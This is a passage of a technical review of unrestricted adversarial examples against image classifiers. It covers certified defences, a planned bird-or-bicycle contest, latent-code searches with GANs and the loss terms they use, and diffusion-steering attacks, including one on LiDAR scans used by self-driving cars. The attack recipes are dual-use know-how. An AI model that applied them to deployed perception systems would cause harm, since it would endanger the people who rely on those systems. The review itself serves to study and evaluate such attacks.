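The problem comes from the distance measure, so choosing a better ε doesn't remove it. A suitable measure would always place two pictures of the same thing closer together than two pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could correctly label any new picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

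To test this on digits, the researchers took a picture and searched for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used that second picture to work out how to change the first within the permitted limit. They also edited some pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.4, the automatic method changed people's answer on 37 of 100 pictures, and hand editing changed it 88% of the time.

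One of the models they tested was certified for this same limit, with guaranteed accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatic pictures, consistent with the guarantee, but it agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy as agreement with the original labels. Song and colleagues also fooled certified classifiers, using generated pictures that were beyond the certified distance from any original.

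The undefended network did better on the pictures that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3. It gave the new label 33% of the time, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. People relabelled only 21 of the 100 automatically generated pictures at that limit, so the exact figures mean little. But networks trained to resist larger changes matched people's labels less often, and even training at limits below 0.1 made a network match them less often than the undefended one did.

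Such a model can still score well on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the tidiness of the digit collection, whose pictures are all centred and straightened. Different digits are rarely similar enough to make the training contradictory, so the model can rely on crude regularities. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, though surely not in handwriting generally. Training on rotated and shifted copies reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

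These experiments date from 2020 and used limits roughly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They used digits because no other task then had models that could resist changes big enough to alter the label. There is less evidence for photographs at the usual limits, although the relabelling by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some pictures no longer fit their original label even at 8/255.

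### Photographs that nobody altered

More recent evidence comes from much larger models. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with text from the web, and it can classify a photograph by checking which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a cat", fits best. Other developers have made robust CLIP models by training CLIP further on small-change attacks. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models that link pictures and text, including six robust CLIP models.

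Jia and colleagues compared robust CLIP models with standard CLIP on several test sets, including ImageNet-A and RTA-100. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unmodified photographs, chosen because an older type of network gave the correct label less than 15% confidence. People label about 90% of them correctly. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck on them, such as a printed or handwritten label naming something else. The robust models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below standard CLIP on both, although the two groups did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Jia and colleagues report that the robust models did worse in most of their comparisons, which also covered outlining objects and answering questions about pictures.

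Nobody tailored these photographs to the models under test, so the figures measure performance on a fixed set of hard pictures, not against a determined attacker. The audit also compares families of models (six robust CLIP models and three from OpenAI), so differences in size or design may explain some of the gap. Still, the audit suggests that the digit results were not peculiar to small networks. The best family overall was SigLIP2, whose makers used different data and a different training objective. Jia and colleagues think its broader training data may be the reason, but they did not test that separately.

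### How much does the small-change rule leave out?

Brown and colleagues tried to put a number on it. They counted all possible pictures of 229 by 229 pixels and asked what share lies within the permitted distance of any picture in an ImageNet test set. There are 52,441 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^52441 pictures. A limit of 16 steps up or down leaves each pixel about 32 values. With 40,152 test pictures, the share is at most

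40,152 × 32^52441 / 256^52441 = 40,152 × (1/8)^52441 ≈ 10^−47354.

The printed answer, 10^−4494, doesn't follow from the formula, which gives about 10^−47,354. The base-10 logarithm of 8 is about 0.90309, and multiplying it by 52,441 gives 47,358.9. Accounting for the 40,152 test pictures reduces that by only 4.6. The estimate also treats each pixel as a single grey value, and allowing for three colours would roughly triple the exponent.

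The correction makes the share far smaller, but the number was never good evidence. Nearly all of the 256^52441 arrays are unrecognisable static, which would have been excluded from the contest that Brown and colleagues were planning. The relevant figure is the share of valid pictures that lie near a test picture, but nobody knows how to count valid pictures. The calculation would also give a tiny share for almost any limit, because the result mostly reflects the number of pixels. If every pixel could move by 64 steps either way, enough to turn some pictures into pictures of something else, the share would still be about 10^−15782. Better evidence for the same conclusion is that a new photograph of a bird will almost never match an old one to within 16 steps at every pixel.

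### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest, on behalf of a team from Google and OpenAI, to measure how well defences resist attacks that aren't limited to small changes. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. A single confident mistake was enough to break a defence. The organisers wanted a task that was trivial for people but impossible to solve with a hand-written program.

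Attackers would have full access to the model, including its weights and the code for training and running it. Each week the organisers would publish the new attacks and send the pictures to the judges, and defenders could appeal against any picture they thought was ambiguous. A new defence would have to survive every adversarial picture submitted before it. Half the prize money would go to the first selected defence to stay unbroken for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

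The warm-up before that used fixed attacks: 1,000 pictures with l-infinity changes, 1,000 with rotations and shifts, and 100 with l2 changes. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a catalogue's copy of the project page, lists the scores as accuracies at 80% coverage, meaning that a model could leave out a fifth of the pictures.

| Model | Task | Rotations and shifts | l-infinity changes | l2 changes |
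|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Two digits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | Two digits | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | Bird or bicycle | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Entry of January 2019 | Bird or bicycle | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry of December 2019 | Bird or bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both digit models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. The one adversarially trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues still got every rotated or shifted digit wrong.

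The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues had shown that a few lines of code could stop both pixel attacks without improving the classifier. Their code added random noise to each picture and then reported only the winning label, as a 1 for that label and a 0 for the other. The l-infinity attack adjusts the picture based on how the scores change, so scores that are always exactly 0 or 1 give it no guidance. The l2 attack moves along the boundary between the two labels, and the noise shifts that boundary a little on every run. An attacker who could read the code would ignore the reported scores and attack the underlying network. The code did nothing against rotations and shifts, since that attack tries every combination on its grid.

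The December 2019 entry probably did not depend on such a trick. Judging by its name and lead author, it used the method from *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). On the full ImageNet task, that method kept 47% accuracy under a strong white-box attack limited to changes of 4/255. The two scores don't conflict, because telling birds from bicycles is much easier than choosing among 1,000 labels, especially for a model that may skip a fifth of the pictures. But at 47%, the method was still far from solving even the small-change problem in general.

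According to the copy at Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking that entry in April 2020 and preparing to launch the full contest. The code for Brown and colleagues' project last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a listing updated in December 2025. The project page has scores only for the warm-up and describes the full contest as yet to begin. The full contest apparently never ran, so no model has faced 90 days of unrestricted attack under its rules.

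## How does a generative model make such inputs findable?

The contest rules allowed any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, but an attacker would still have had to find one that the model got wrong. Making new pictures until one fails is slow against a good model. If a digit classifier errs on one picture in 200, the attacker has to write, scan and label about 200 digits for each failure. Searching through possible arrays of pixels is faster, but nearly all of them look like random noise. The attacker needs a supply of new, correctly labelled pictures that people would recognise.

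A class-conditional generator supplies both, at least approximately. It takes a latent code z and a label y and outputs a picture g(z, y) that is meant to show y. With y fixed at "7", different codes give different 7s, so the attacker can search over codes instead of pixels. The code is usually much shorter than the picture. One of the digit generators that Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) tested in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* uses 100 numbers to produce 784 pixels.

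Suppose the generator g were perfect, so that every code z gave a valid picture of the requested label y and every valid picture had a code. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier f would then be exactly the pictures g(z, y) for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y, and nobody would need to look at them to confirm it.

### The generator

Song and colleagues used AC-GAN, a design from *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016). GAN stands for generative adversarial network, where "adversarial" refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to adversarial examples. The generator turns random codes into pictures. The discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that are harder to tell from real ones.

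AC-GAN adds an auxiliary classifier, which learns to label both real and generated pictures. Training rewards the generator when this classifier assigns the requested label y to the generated picture, which ties y to what the picture shows. The code z determines everything else, such as slant and thickness. Song and colleagues drew each number in z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

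### The search

Their attack needs white-box access. Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people read as a 4 and the classifier labels 9. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and set z = z⁰. The picture g(z⁰, 4) is probably an ordinary 4 that the classifier gets right.
2. Run the classifier on g(z, 4) and compute a loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the code. The calculation runs backwards through the classifier to the pixels, and then through the generator to z.
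4. Adjust z to reduce the loss, and repeat for 100 to 500 rounds, depending on the experiment.
5. If the classifier now outputs 9, keep the picture. Otherwise draw a new code and start again.

The loss has three terms, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the weight of the last two:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

The term that makes the target err is

L₀ = −log f(9 | g(z, 4)),

where f(9 | …) is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a 9. At 1% confidence L₀ is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1. If any wrong label will do, the attacker uses the classifier's most confident wrong label instead of 9.

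The term that keeps the search near its starting point is

L₁ = the average, over the m numbers in the code, of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0).

Each number in the code can move up to ε from its starting value without penalty (0.1 in the digit experiments), and beyond that the penalty grows with distance. Song and colleagues included this penalty for variety, because without it every search for a given label might end at the same picture. It probably also helps to keep the picture a 4, since most random starting codes produce a 4.

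The last term checks the label:

L₂ = −log c(4 | g(z, 4)),

where c is the auxiliary classifier. It is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises a 4.

A variant of the attack adds a little noise to the generated picture:

x = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

Here τ contains one adjustable number per pixel, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε_attack. The search adjusts τ and z together, so the attacker can combine a new picture with small adversarial changes to its pixels.

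Restricted attacks are a special case of this variant. Suppose the generator g is a lookup table, where z is the number of a picture in the test set and g returns that picture. If λ₁ is so large that the search cannot leave its starting picture, and λ₂ is zero, the search can adjust only the noise. The procedure is then much like the standard gradient attack inside the ε-ball. A generator provides a practically endless supply of originals instead of a fixed list.

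### What it achieved in 2018

Song and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (the standard collection of handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into female and male). They chose tasks in which paid online workers could label the images without much doubt. To check the labelling, they gave the workers real MNIST digits, and the majority vote of five workers matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

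The search keeps only pictures that fool the classifier. The success rate is the share of these pictures to which a majority of the workers gave the intended label, so it doesn't measure how many searches failed.

Two of the targets were MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each, the attack produced 1,000 pictures per digit, without added noise, and counted any wrong label as a success. It succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first classifier and 88.8% against the second. The certificates guaranteed that an attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on no more than 35.0% and 5.8% of the dataset's pictures, respectively.

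Those figures have different denominators, so the gap between them overstates the difference. The caps are shares of all the pictures an attacker might start from, while the success rates are shares of pictures already selected for fooling the classifier. A reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues also called the comparison somewhat misleading, because the defences were built for a different threat model.

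Song and colleagues acknowledge that the attack did not break the defences. If the classifier labels a certified 4 correctly, it also labels every picture in the ball around that image as a 4, so every generated 4 that it mislabelled lay outside all such balls.

Success rates were also far below average for pictures meant to show a 1, at only 48.3% and 57.3%, while no other digit fell below 80%. The 1s account for almost two-fifths of all the pictures that people did not label as intended. A likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so a small addition can easily turn it into something else.

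Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do as well by allowing larger pixel changes. They raised the limit to 0.31 for the first defence and 0.2 for the second, and an ordinary gradient attack then succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then showed people an attack picture beside a real digit and asked which was synthetic, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Target | Large pixel changes spotted | Generated pictures spotted |
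|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues' defence | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong's defence | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated pictures were harder to spot, but people still picked them out more than three-quarters of the time. Another reviewer thought the large pixel changes mostly gave the digits a fuzzy background, which is easy to see against MNIST's plain black but doesn't make the digit itself look wrong. The test may therefore have measured background noise more than realism, and the reviewer suggested repeating it on richer pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10.

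The other targets were adversarially trained networks. For these, the attacker had to make the network give a particular wrong label, with 100 pictures for each pair of intended and wrong labels.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Success of small-change attack | Success of generated pictures | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
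| Adversarially trained, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Adversarially trained, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Here too, the small-change column covers all pictures attacked, while the generated columns cover only pictures that already fooled the network. Noise helped on house numbers but hurt on faces, so it wasn't clearly useful against the network under attack.

It was more useful for transfer. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the MNIST pictures that had fooled the Mądry network and passed the human check.

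| Other classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | On generated pictures | On generated pictures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, a different design, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

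Without noise, most of the pictures fooled only the network used in the search. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly. The attack therefore transferred poorly, but the result is good evidence that most of the pictures were clear enough to recognize as the intended class. An attacker with only black-box access would do better with the noisy version, perhaps because noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is a sizeable pixel attack on its own.

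### Why are there errors near a random code?

Song and colleagues explained their results by carrying the linear explanation over from pixels to codes. They treated the generator and the classifier as one function, which takes a code and returns a score s(g(z, y)), and assumed that this combined score is nearly linear:

s(g(z, y)) ≈ w·z + b.

As with pixels, small changes to every number in the code then add up to a total shift of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The paper gives the total as ε·m, which assumes an average absolute weight of 1. The sum has far fewer terms than it would for pixels, but each weight may be larger because each number in the code affects many pixels.

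The argument assumes an ideal generator that always produces a valid picture of the requested label, but people rejected some of the generator's pictures. It also assumes near-linearity, which matters less than the paper suggests, because Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a result about codes drawn from a normal distribution that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundaries.

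Their theorem can be applied to a generator with y fixed at one label. Let p be the share of random codes for which the classifier does not output y. The share of codes that lie within straight-line distance t of such a code is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t),

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below a. If the classifier disagrees with the requested label on 1% of codes, Φ⁻¹(p) is about −2.33, so at least half of all codes lie within 2.33 of a disagreement. At one in a million, the distance is still only about 4.75. For comparison, two random codes of 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart. Spread over 100 numbers, a step of 2.33 moves each by only 0.23.

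The bound is exact when the boundary in the space of codes is flat, as it is for a linear score. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are most robust in that case. Disagreements are therefore farthest away when the score is nearly linear, and any other boundary shape brings them at least as close for the same p. The theorem guarantees that a disagreement is nearby but doesn't show how to find it. Near-linearity may still explain why the search is easy, because a gradient is a reliable guide on a nearly linear function.

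However, p includes every disagreement between the requested label and the classifier's answer, even when the generator drew the wrong thing and the classifier was right. The theorem also applies to people if their majority vote is treated as the classifier. If 1% of the codes for "4" give pictures that people do not see as a 4, then at least half of all codes for "4" lie within 2.33 of such a code. The search could therefore end at a picture that the classifier gets wrong or at one that the generator drew wrong.

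### When the generator and the classifier disagree, which is wrong?

A made-up case shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attacker generates 10,000 pictures at random codes, that 1% show the wrong class, and that the classifier mislabels 0.5% of the good ones. If the classifier correctly names what the bad pictures show, the disagreements are

- 100 pictures that the generator drew wrongly
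- about 50 pictures (0.5% of 9,900) that the classifier got wrong.

Although the generator is right 99% of the time, only about 50 of the 150 disagreements are real errors by the classifier. Improving the classifier lowers that share. If it mislabels only 0.1% of the good pictures, about 10 of 110 disagreements are real errors. So generators have to improve along with classifiers, or the attacker will collect mostly false alarms.

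The success rates of 84% to 91% are much higher than one in three, but Song and colleagues didn't sample at random. Their search started from a code that probably gave a good picture and moved towards codes where the classifier disagreed with the intended label. The mix of real errors and false alarms depends on whether the classifier's answer or the content of the picture changes first as the code moves.

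An appendix to the paper argues that the classifier's answer should change first. A generator turns a few numbers into many, and a classifier turns many into a few. The appendix models each as a table of independent random weights with m inputs and n outputs, where no weight is larger than K. If each input moves by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average output moves by at most

4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm.

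The bound shrinks with more outputs or fewer inputs. Song and colleagues infer that a small change to the code should affect the picture less than the resulting change in the picture affects the classifier's scores.

The bound as stated is too weak to support this. Each output is a sum of m terms, and each term can change by at most εK, so each output can change by at most εKm. That limit is already smaller than the appendix's bound, and it doesn't depend on the number of outputs.

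Assuming that the weights average zero can repair the argument, because it removes the final εKm from the bound. With 100 inputs, 784 outputs, ε = 0.1, K = 1 and δ = 1%, the average pixel then moves by at most about 1.2, compared with the 10 that simple addition allows. For a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the bound is larger than the 78.4 that simple addition allows, so it provides no such protection.

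Even so, this claim is about random tables of independent weights, and a trained network's weights are far from independent. Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong and do not claim to have proved the result for non-linear networks. How much the pixels change also doesn't determine what a picture shows, as Goodfellow's 4 and 9 illustrate.

### What the auxiliary classifier adds

The term L₂ is meant to remove the generator's mistakes during the search. In the made-up case, suppose the auxiliary classifier rejects 90 of the 100 badly drawn pictures and wrongly rejects 5 of the 50 real errors. Of the 55 disagreements left, 45 (82%) are real errors.

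This works only if the auxiliary classifier's mistakes differ from those of the target and the generator. If it shares the target's mistakes, it rejects the pictures that the attacker wants. Song and colleagues hypothesised that its mistakes were fairly unrelated to the target's. Mistakes shared with the generator may be the bigger danger. Training rewarded the generator for any picture that the auxiliary classifier accepted, so a bad 4 that the classifier mistook for a good one would have earned the same reward as a real 4.

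The results on digits do not test any of this because, according to the paper's list of settings, λ₂ was zero in every MNIST run. The searches against the two certified defences and the Mądry network therefore did not use the auxiliary classifier. Its weight was 100 on house numbers and faces, but without matching runs at zero, those results cannot show how much it helped.

The auxiliary classifier also affects which pictures the generator can make. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) shows that rewarding the generator for recognisable labels can narrow the range of pictures it makes for each class, and describes earlier work in which AC-GAN produced too few pictures near the boundary between classes. This narrowing makes the labels more reliable, though it also leaves out unusual but valid pictures, which are probably among those that classifiers most often get wrong.

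### What the human labels add

The evidence that the classifiers were wrong comes from the workers, because the auxiliary classifier was switched off for digits and its effect was not measured elsewhere. The workers can catch pictures that the generator drew wrongly, whatever the cause, but their votes are sometimes close. All five agreed on only about half of the adversarial pictures, though the share varied by dataset. The bird-or-bicycle contest's rule that every judge must agree would have excluded the rest.

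Counting an attack as successful only when people see the intended label is also slightly too strict. Suppose the generator was supposed to draw a 4, people see a 9, and the classifier outputs 7. The classifier is wrong, so the picture belongs to A_u, but Song and colleagues would have counted it as a failed attack.

Generated faces raise a different problem because, unlike a photograph of a celebrity, they show no real person, so their labels can only be what people say they look like. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues used a newer generator to attack the same kind of classifier, and noticed that the search sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine. These changes moved the picture itself towards the label the attacker wanted from the classifier.

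### How often later searches found real errors

Software-testing researchers have since run similar searches and asked people about the results. Their success rates are often much lower than those of Song and colleagues.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) assessed separately whether a generated picture is valid and whether it keeps its original label, which a single success rate would combine. They tested two tools that search with generative models, using pictures of the digit 5. Nearly all the handwritten digits were valid, but only 58% and 54% of the valid ones were still 5s. For house numbers, only 9% and 46% of the valid pictures were still 5s. The tool with the 9% result produced valid pictures 90% of the time, so most of its output was valid house numbers that were no longer 5s.

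Automatic checks did not catch this. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators, each of which learns to reconstruct pictures from the dataset and rejects any it reconstructs badly. Both accepted every house number from the tool that scored 9%. A 5 that has become a 1 still looks like the pictures in the dataset, so checking for resemblance does not rule it out.

Maryam and colleagues ran one search method on several kinds of generator. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores. The search keeps 25 codes, scores each by the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other, and builds the next set by mixing and randomly altering the best ten. A score below zero means that the classifier has changed its answer, and the search stops. Two people then judged each picture. These are some of the results with the larger of two step sizes:

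| Generator and task | Pictures that changed the classifier's answer | Valid | Valid with the expected label | Share that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, handwritten digits | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| GAN, house numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| Diffusion model, photographs of pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The usual measure of success is whether the classifier's answer changed, and all three searches achieved this on at least 97% of their starting pictures. Only the human check showed a difference between the house-number and pizza searches, as fewer than one in five house-number changes was a clear error. The researchers left out pictures when the two people checking them disagreed about validity, so some of those may have been real errors too. The gap from Song's figures could come from different generators, targets or voting rules, among other causes. Song's search also penalized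 distance from its starting code, while this one took larger steps whenever it stopped improving.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent paper on searching latent codes, counts a changed prediction as a signal worth testing, not as a definite error.

### Getting fewer false alarms

Poursaeed and colleagues objected that small steps in Song's latent codes can change the picture a great deal. They instead used StyleGAN, which converts the code into separate settings for each layer of the generator. Early layers control large features such as viewpoint, and later ones control colour and fine detail. The search adjusts those settings or the generator's internal noise, and usually needs at most 15 steps. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures of scenes, cars and cats, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. The choice of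 subjects may have raised this figure, since a few small steps are less likely to turn a car into a cat than a 4 into a 9.

Another is to keep to typical pictures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled each code w towards the average code w̄ before searching:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and smaller values bring it closer to the average. On MNIST, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of pictures that people accepted from 44% to 80%, but the accepted pictures became more alike, with their average visual difference falling from 0.194 to 0.152. The percentages are rough because each setting had only about 25 pictures, but the trade-off is consistent with AC-GAN's narrowed classes. Typical pictures are easier to label, but a search limited to them covers less of what a real attacker could submit.

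Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, instead ask whether a change should affect the classifier's answer. Their system changes one StyleGAN setting at a time and records how far the classifier's score moves. When the score moves a lot, a model that handles both images and text identifies what changed. Removing the glasses from a face should change the answer of a classifier that detects glasses, but if altering only the eyebrows or the sunlight changes it, the classifier is relying on something irrelevant.

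The new picture can therefore copy its label from the old one, as under the small-change rule. The kind of change justifies the copying, however many pixels it affects. This works only if the edit changes one feature without disturbing the others, which StyleGAN allows only imperfectly, and if the second model describes the change correctly. When a change does affect the glasses, that model also has to supply the new label, so the label is only as reliable as the model's description of the picture.

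## Do the images made by newer generators pass as genuine?

Researchers now use "unrestricted" for both images made from scratch, like those of Song and colleagues, and large edits to a real photograph's colour, texture, shape or latent code. To pass as genuine, an image made from scratch must look like a real photograph, while an edited photograph must look unedited.

### Changing colours and textures

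*Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduced its own colour attack, traces this kind of editing back to Hosseini and Poovendran, who shifted the hue and saturation of a whole picture. Like many papers on unrestricted attacks, it describes them as making large changes to a picture that people may still not notice.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presented an influential early version. Its colour attack, cAdv, keeps only the lightness of a photograph and has a neural network recolour it. The network accepts hints, small patches of colour at chosen points, which the attack adjusts until the target model gives the wrong label. To keep the result believable, the attack takes hints from the original where the colour is predictable, as on a grey road, and leaves more freedom where it isn't, as on an umbrella. When the researchers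 altered the colouring network itself, with no hints, a road turned blue and the classifier labelled the picture a tench, a kind of fish, although the car on the road was still plainly visible.

The texture attack, tAdv, copies texture from a photograph of the class that the attacker wants the model to report. Both tAdv and the colour attack had white-box access to the model. On ImageNet photographs from ten classes, ResNet-50, a standard network, gave the attacker's chosen label 99.8% of the time for the main colour version and 98.0% for the main texture version.

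Bhattad and colleagues also tested whether people noticed the edits. Online workers saw an attacked picture next to its original for three seconds, then chose the more realistic one. If they could not tell the difference, they would choose the attacked picture half the time. The paper reports that they chose it 47.6% of the time on average for colour attacks and 43.3% for texture attacks, but its table shows that these are the scores of the best version of each attack. The averages across all four versions of each are about 45% and 42%. Most of these edits were evidently hard to spot in three seconds.

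*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a 2021 contest that included human judgement in the scoring. The organisers, Chen, Mao and colleagues, received 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. In the final round they ran each finalist's program on 5,000 photographs the teams had never seen. Five people compared each successful attack with its original and voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and a picture whose meaning had changed scored nothing. Five people also rated each successful attack's visual quality on a five-level scale.

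The winning team looked for the smallest l-infinity change that would work on each photograph, trying limits from 4 to 64 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. It didn't recolour or redraw anything. Even so, its pictures averaged only 2.85 out of 5 for quality. The rules allowed any edit, but the scoring rewarded staying close to the original, so a small-change attack with an adjustable limit was a sensible way to win.

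### Steering a diffusion model

Most newer attacks use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real pictures in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it. If a user requests a goldfish, the request influences every estimate, and a goldfish gradually appears.

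An attacker can interfere between these steps. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do this with a ready-made generator, so they have no model to train. Suppose the picture should show a goldfish and the attacker wants the target to answer "teapot". At each step the attack

1. removes some noise in the usual way, guided by the request for a goldfish
2. computes how to change the unfinished picture so that the target becomes more confident in "teapot"
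3. changes the picture slightly in that direction and passes it on to the next step.

In symbols, the change is

x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · g,

where x̄ is the picture after the ordinary denoising step and g is the gradient of the logarithm of the target's confidence in "teapot". The attacker sets the strength s, and σ² is the amount of random noise that belongs to that step. Later denoising steps tend to smooth away anything that looks unnatural, so the changes that survive are mostly ones that suit a natural picture. Once the picture is finished, the attack can add noise again, push that noise towards "teapot" too, and repeat the whole run.

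ScoreAdv can work from scratch or from a reference photograph, so it belongs to both families. With a reference, it finds the regions the target relies on most to recognize the object. It blends the photograph into those regions at every step, leaving the rest freer to change.

Huang and Tang tested the attack with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten target models. They used one model at a time to guide the attack, then tried the resulting images on the other nine.

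| Model used for steering | Success against that model | Average success against the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 51.2% |
| VGG19 | 100% | 50.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4% | 49.8% |
| ViT-B | 88.7% | 57.3% |

The averages in the last column are 1.5 to 7.2 percentage points higher than those of AdvDiff, the best earlier diffusion attack in the comparison. An attacker with only black-box access could therefore expect to fool an unfamiliar model about half the time.

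These rates are valid only if the picture still shows a goldfish. The steering comes from a method that uses a classifier's gradient to make a requested object appear, so a push towards "teapot" could in principle produce something that looks like a teapot. ScoreAdv judges success only by the target's answer and treats the requested label as correct. The false alarms seen with earlier generators are therefore possible here too, although the continuing request for a goldfish and the reference photograph should make them less common.

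### Faster attacks, and scenes from a laser scanner

Diffusion attacks can be slow because they may run the generator through hundreds of steps. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) interferes during only 3 to 20 steps, around the point where static begins to turn into a recognisable picture. The attack takes 12 seconds per picture, or 6.6 if it stops early, compared with 125 seconds for ACA, an earlier diffusion attack. The ACA figure is from the ACA paper, so some of the difference may be due to hardware.

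When a VGG network supplied the gradients, TAIGen fooled ResNet 70.6% of the time, MNASNet 80.8% and SqueezeNet 97.8%. (The abstract gives 97.8% for ShuffleNet, but the paper's table lists ShuffleNet at 95.0%.) When ResNet itself supplied the gradients (white-box access), TAIGen fooled it only 68.8% of the time, while an ordinary gradient attack always succeeded. Roy and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 16 out of 255. TAIGen is therefore a restricted attack that uses a diffusion model, and its speed doesn't show how quickly an attacker could make an unrestricted image.

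The same steering works on data other than photographs. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that interpret LiDAR, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. Each scan becomes a grid of 64 by 1,024 distances, and the network labels every point as road, car, building and so on. The generator receives a map of the correct labels and produces a scan to match. The attack starts halfway through denoising, so that the overall scene can form first, and then steers the scan towards labelling errors.

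The researchers made 1,024 scenes based on SemanticKITTI, a collection of driving scans. They used the network CENet to steer the attack, then tested the scenes on both CENet and a second network, RangeNet++. They scored each network by the overlap between the area it assigned to each class and the correct area, averaged over the classes. At medium strength, the attack lowered CENet's score by 46.8% and RangeNet++'s by 40.1%.

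However, both networks did badly on generated scans even without an attack. CENet scored 9.19 out of 100, which the attack lowered to about 4.9, and RangeNet++ scored 18.91. The results for cars are more informative because the networks could recognise cars before the attack. CENet's score for cars fell from 42.1 to 5.8, and RangeNet++'s from 68.5 to 31.3. The correct labels come from the map given to the generator, so if the steering erased a car from the scan, the network would still be penalised for missing it.

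### Fooling the model or looking natural

In the LiDAR experiments, the attacker's strongest steering lowered CENet's score by 64.2% but also made the generated scans less like real ones. The Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of scans and is lower when they are more alike, was 106.9 between real scans and unattacked generated ones. It rose to 108.6 at medium strength and 136.1 at the strongest setting.

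TAIGen shows the same trade-off on faces. Interfering with one denoising step fooled a gender classifier 37.8% of the time, three steps 77.8% and five steps 99.6%. The Fréchet distance from real faces rose from 0.15 to 0.20 to 0.55, even though the single-step attack was allowed larger pixel changes.

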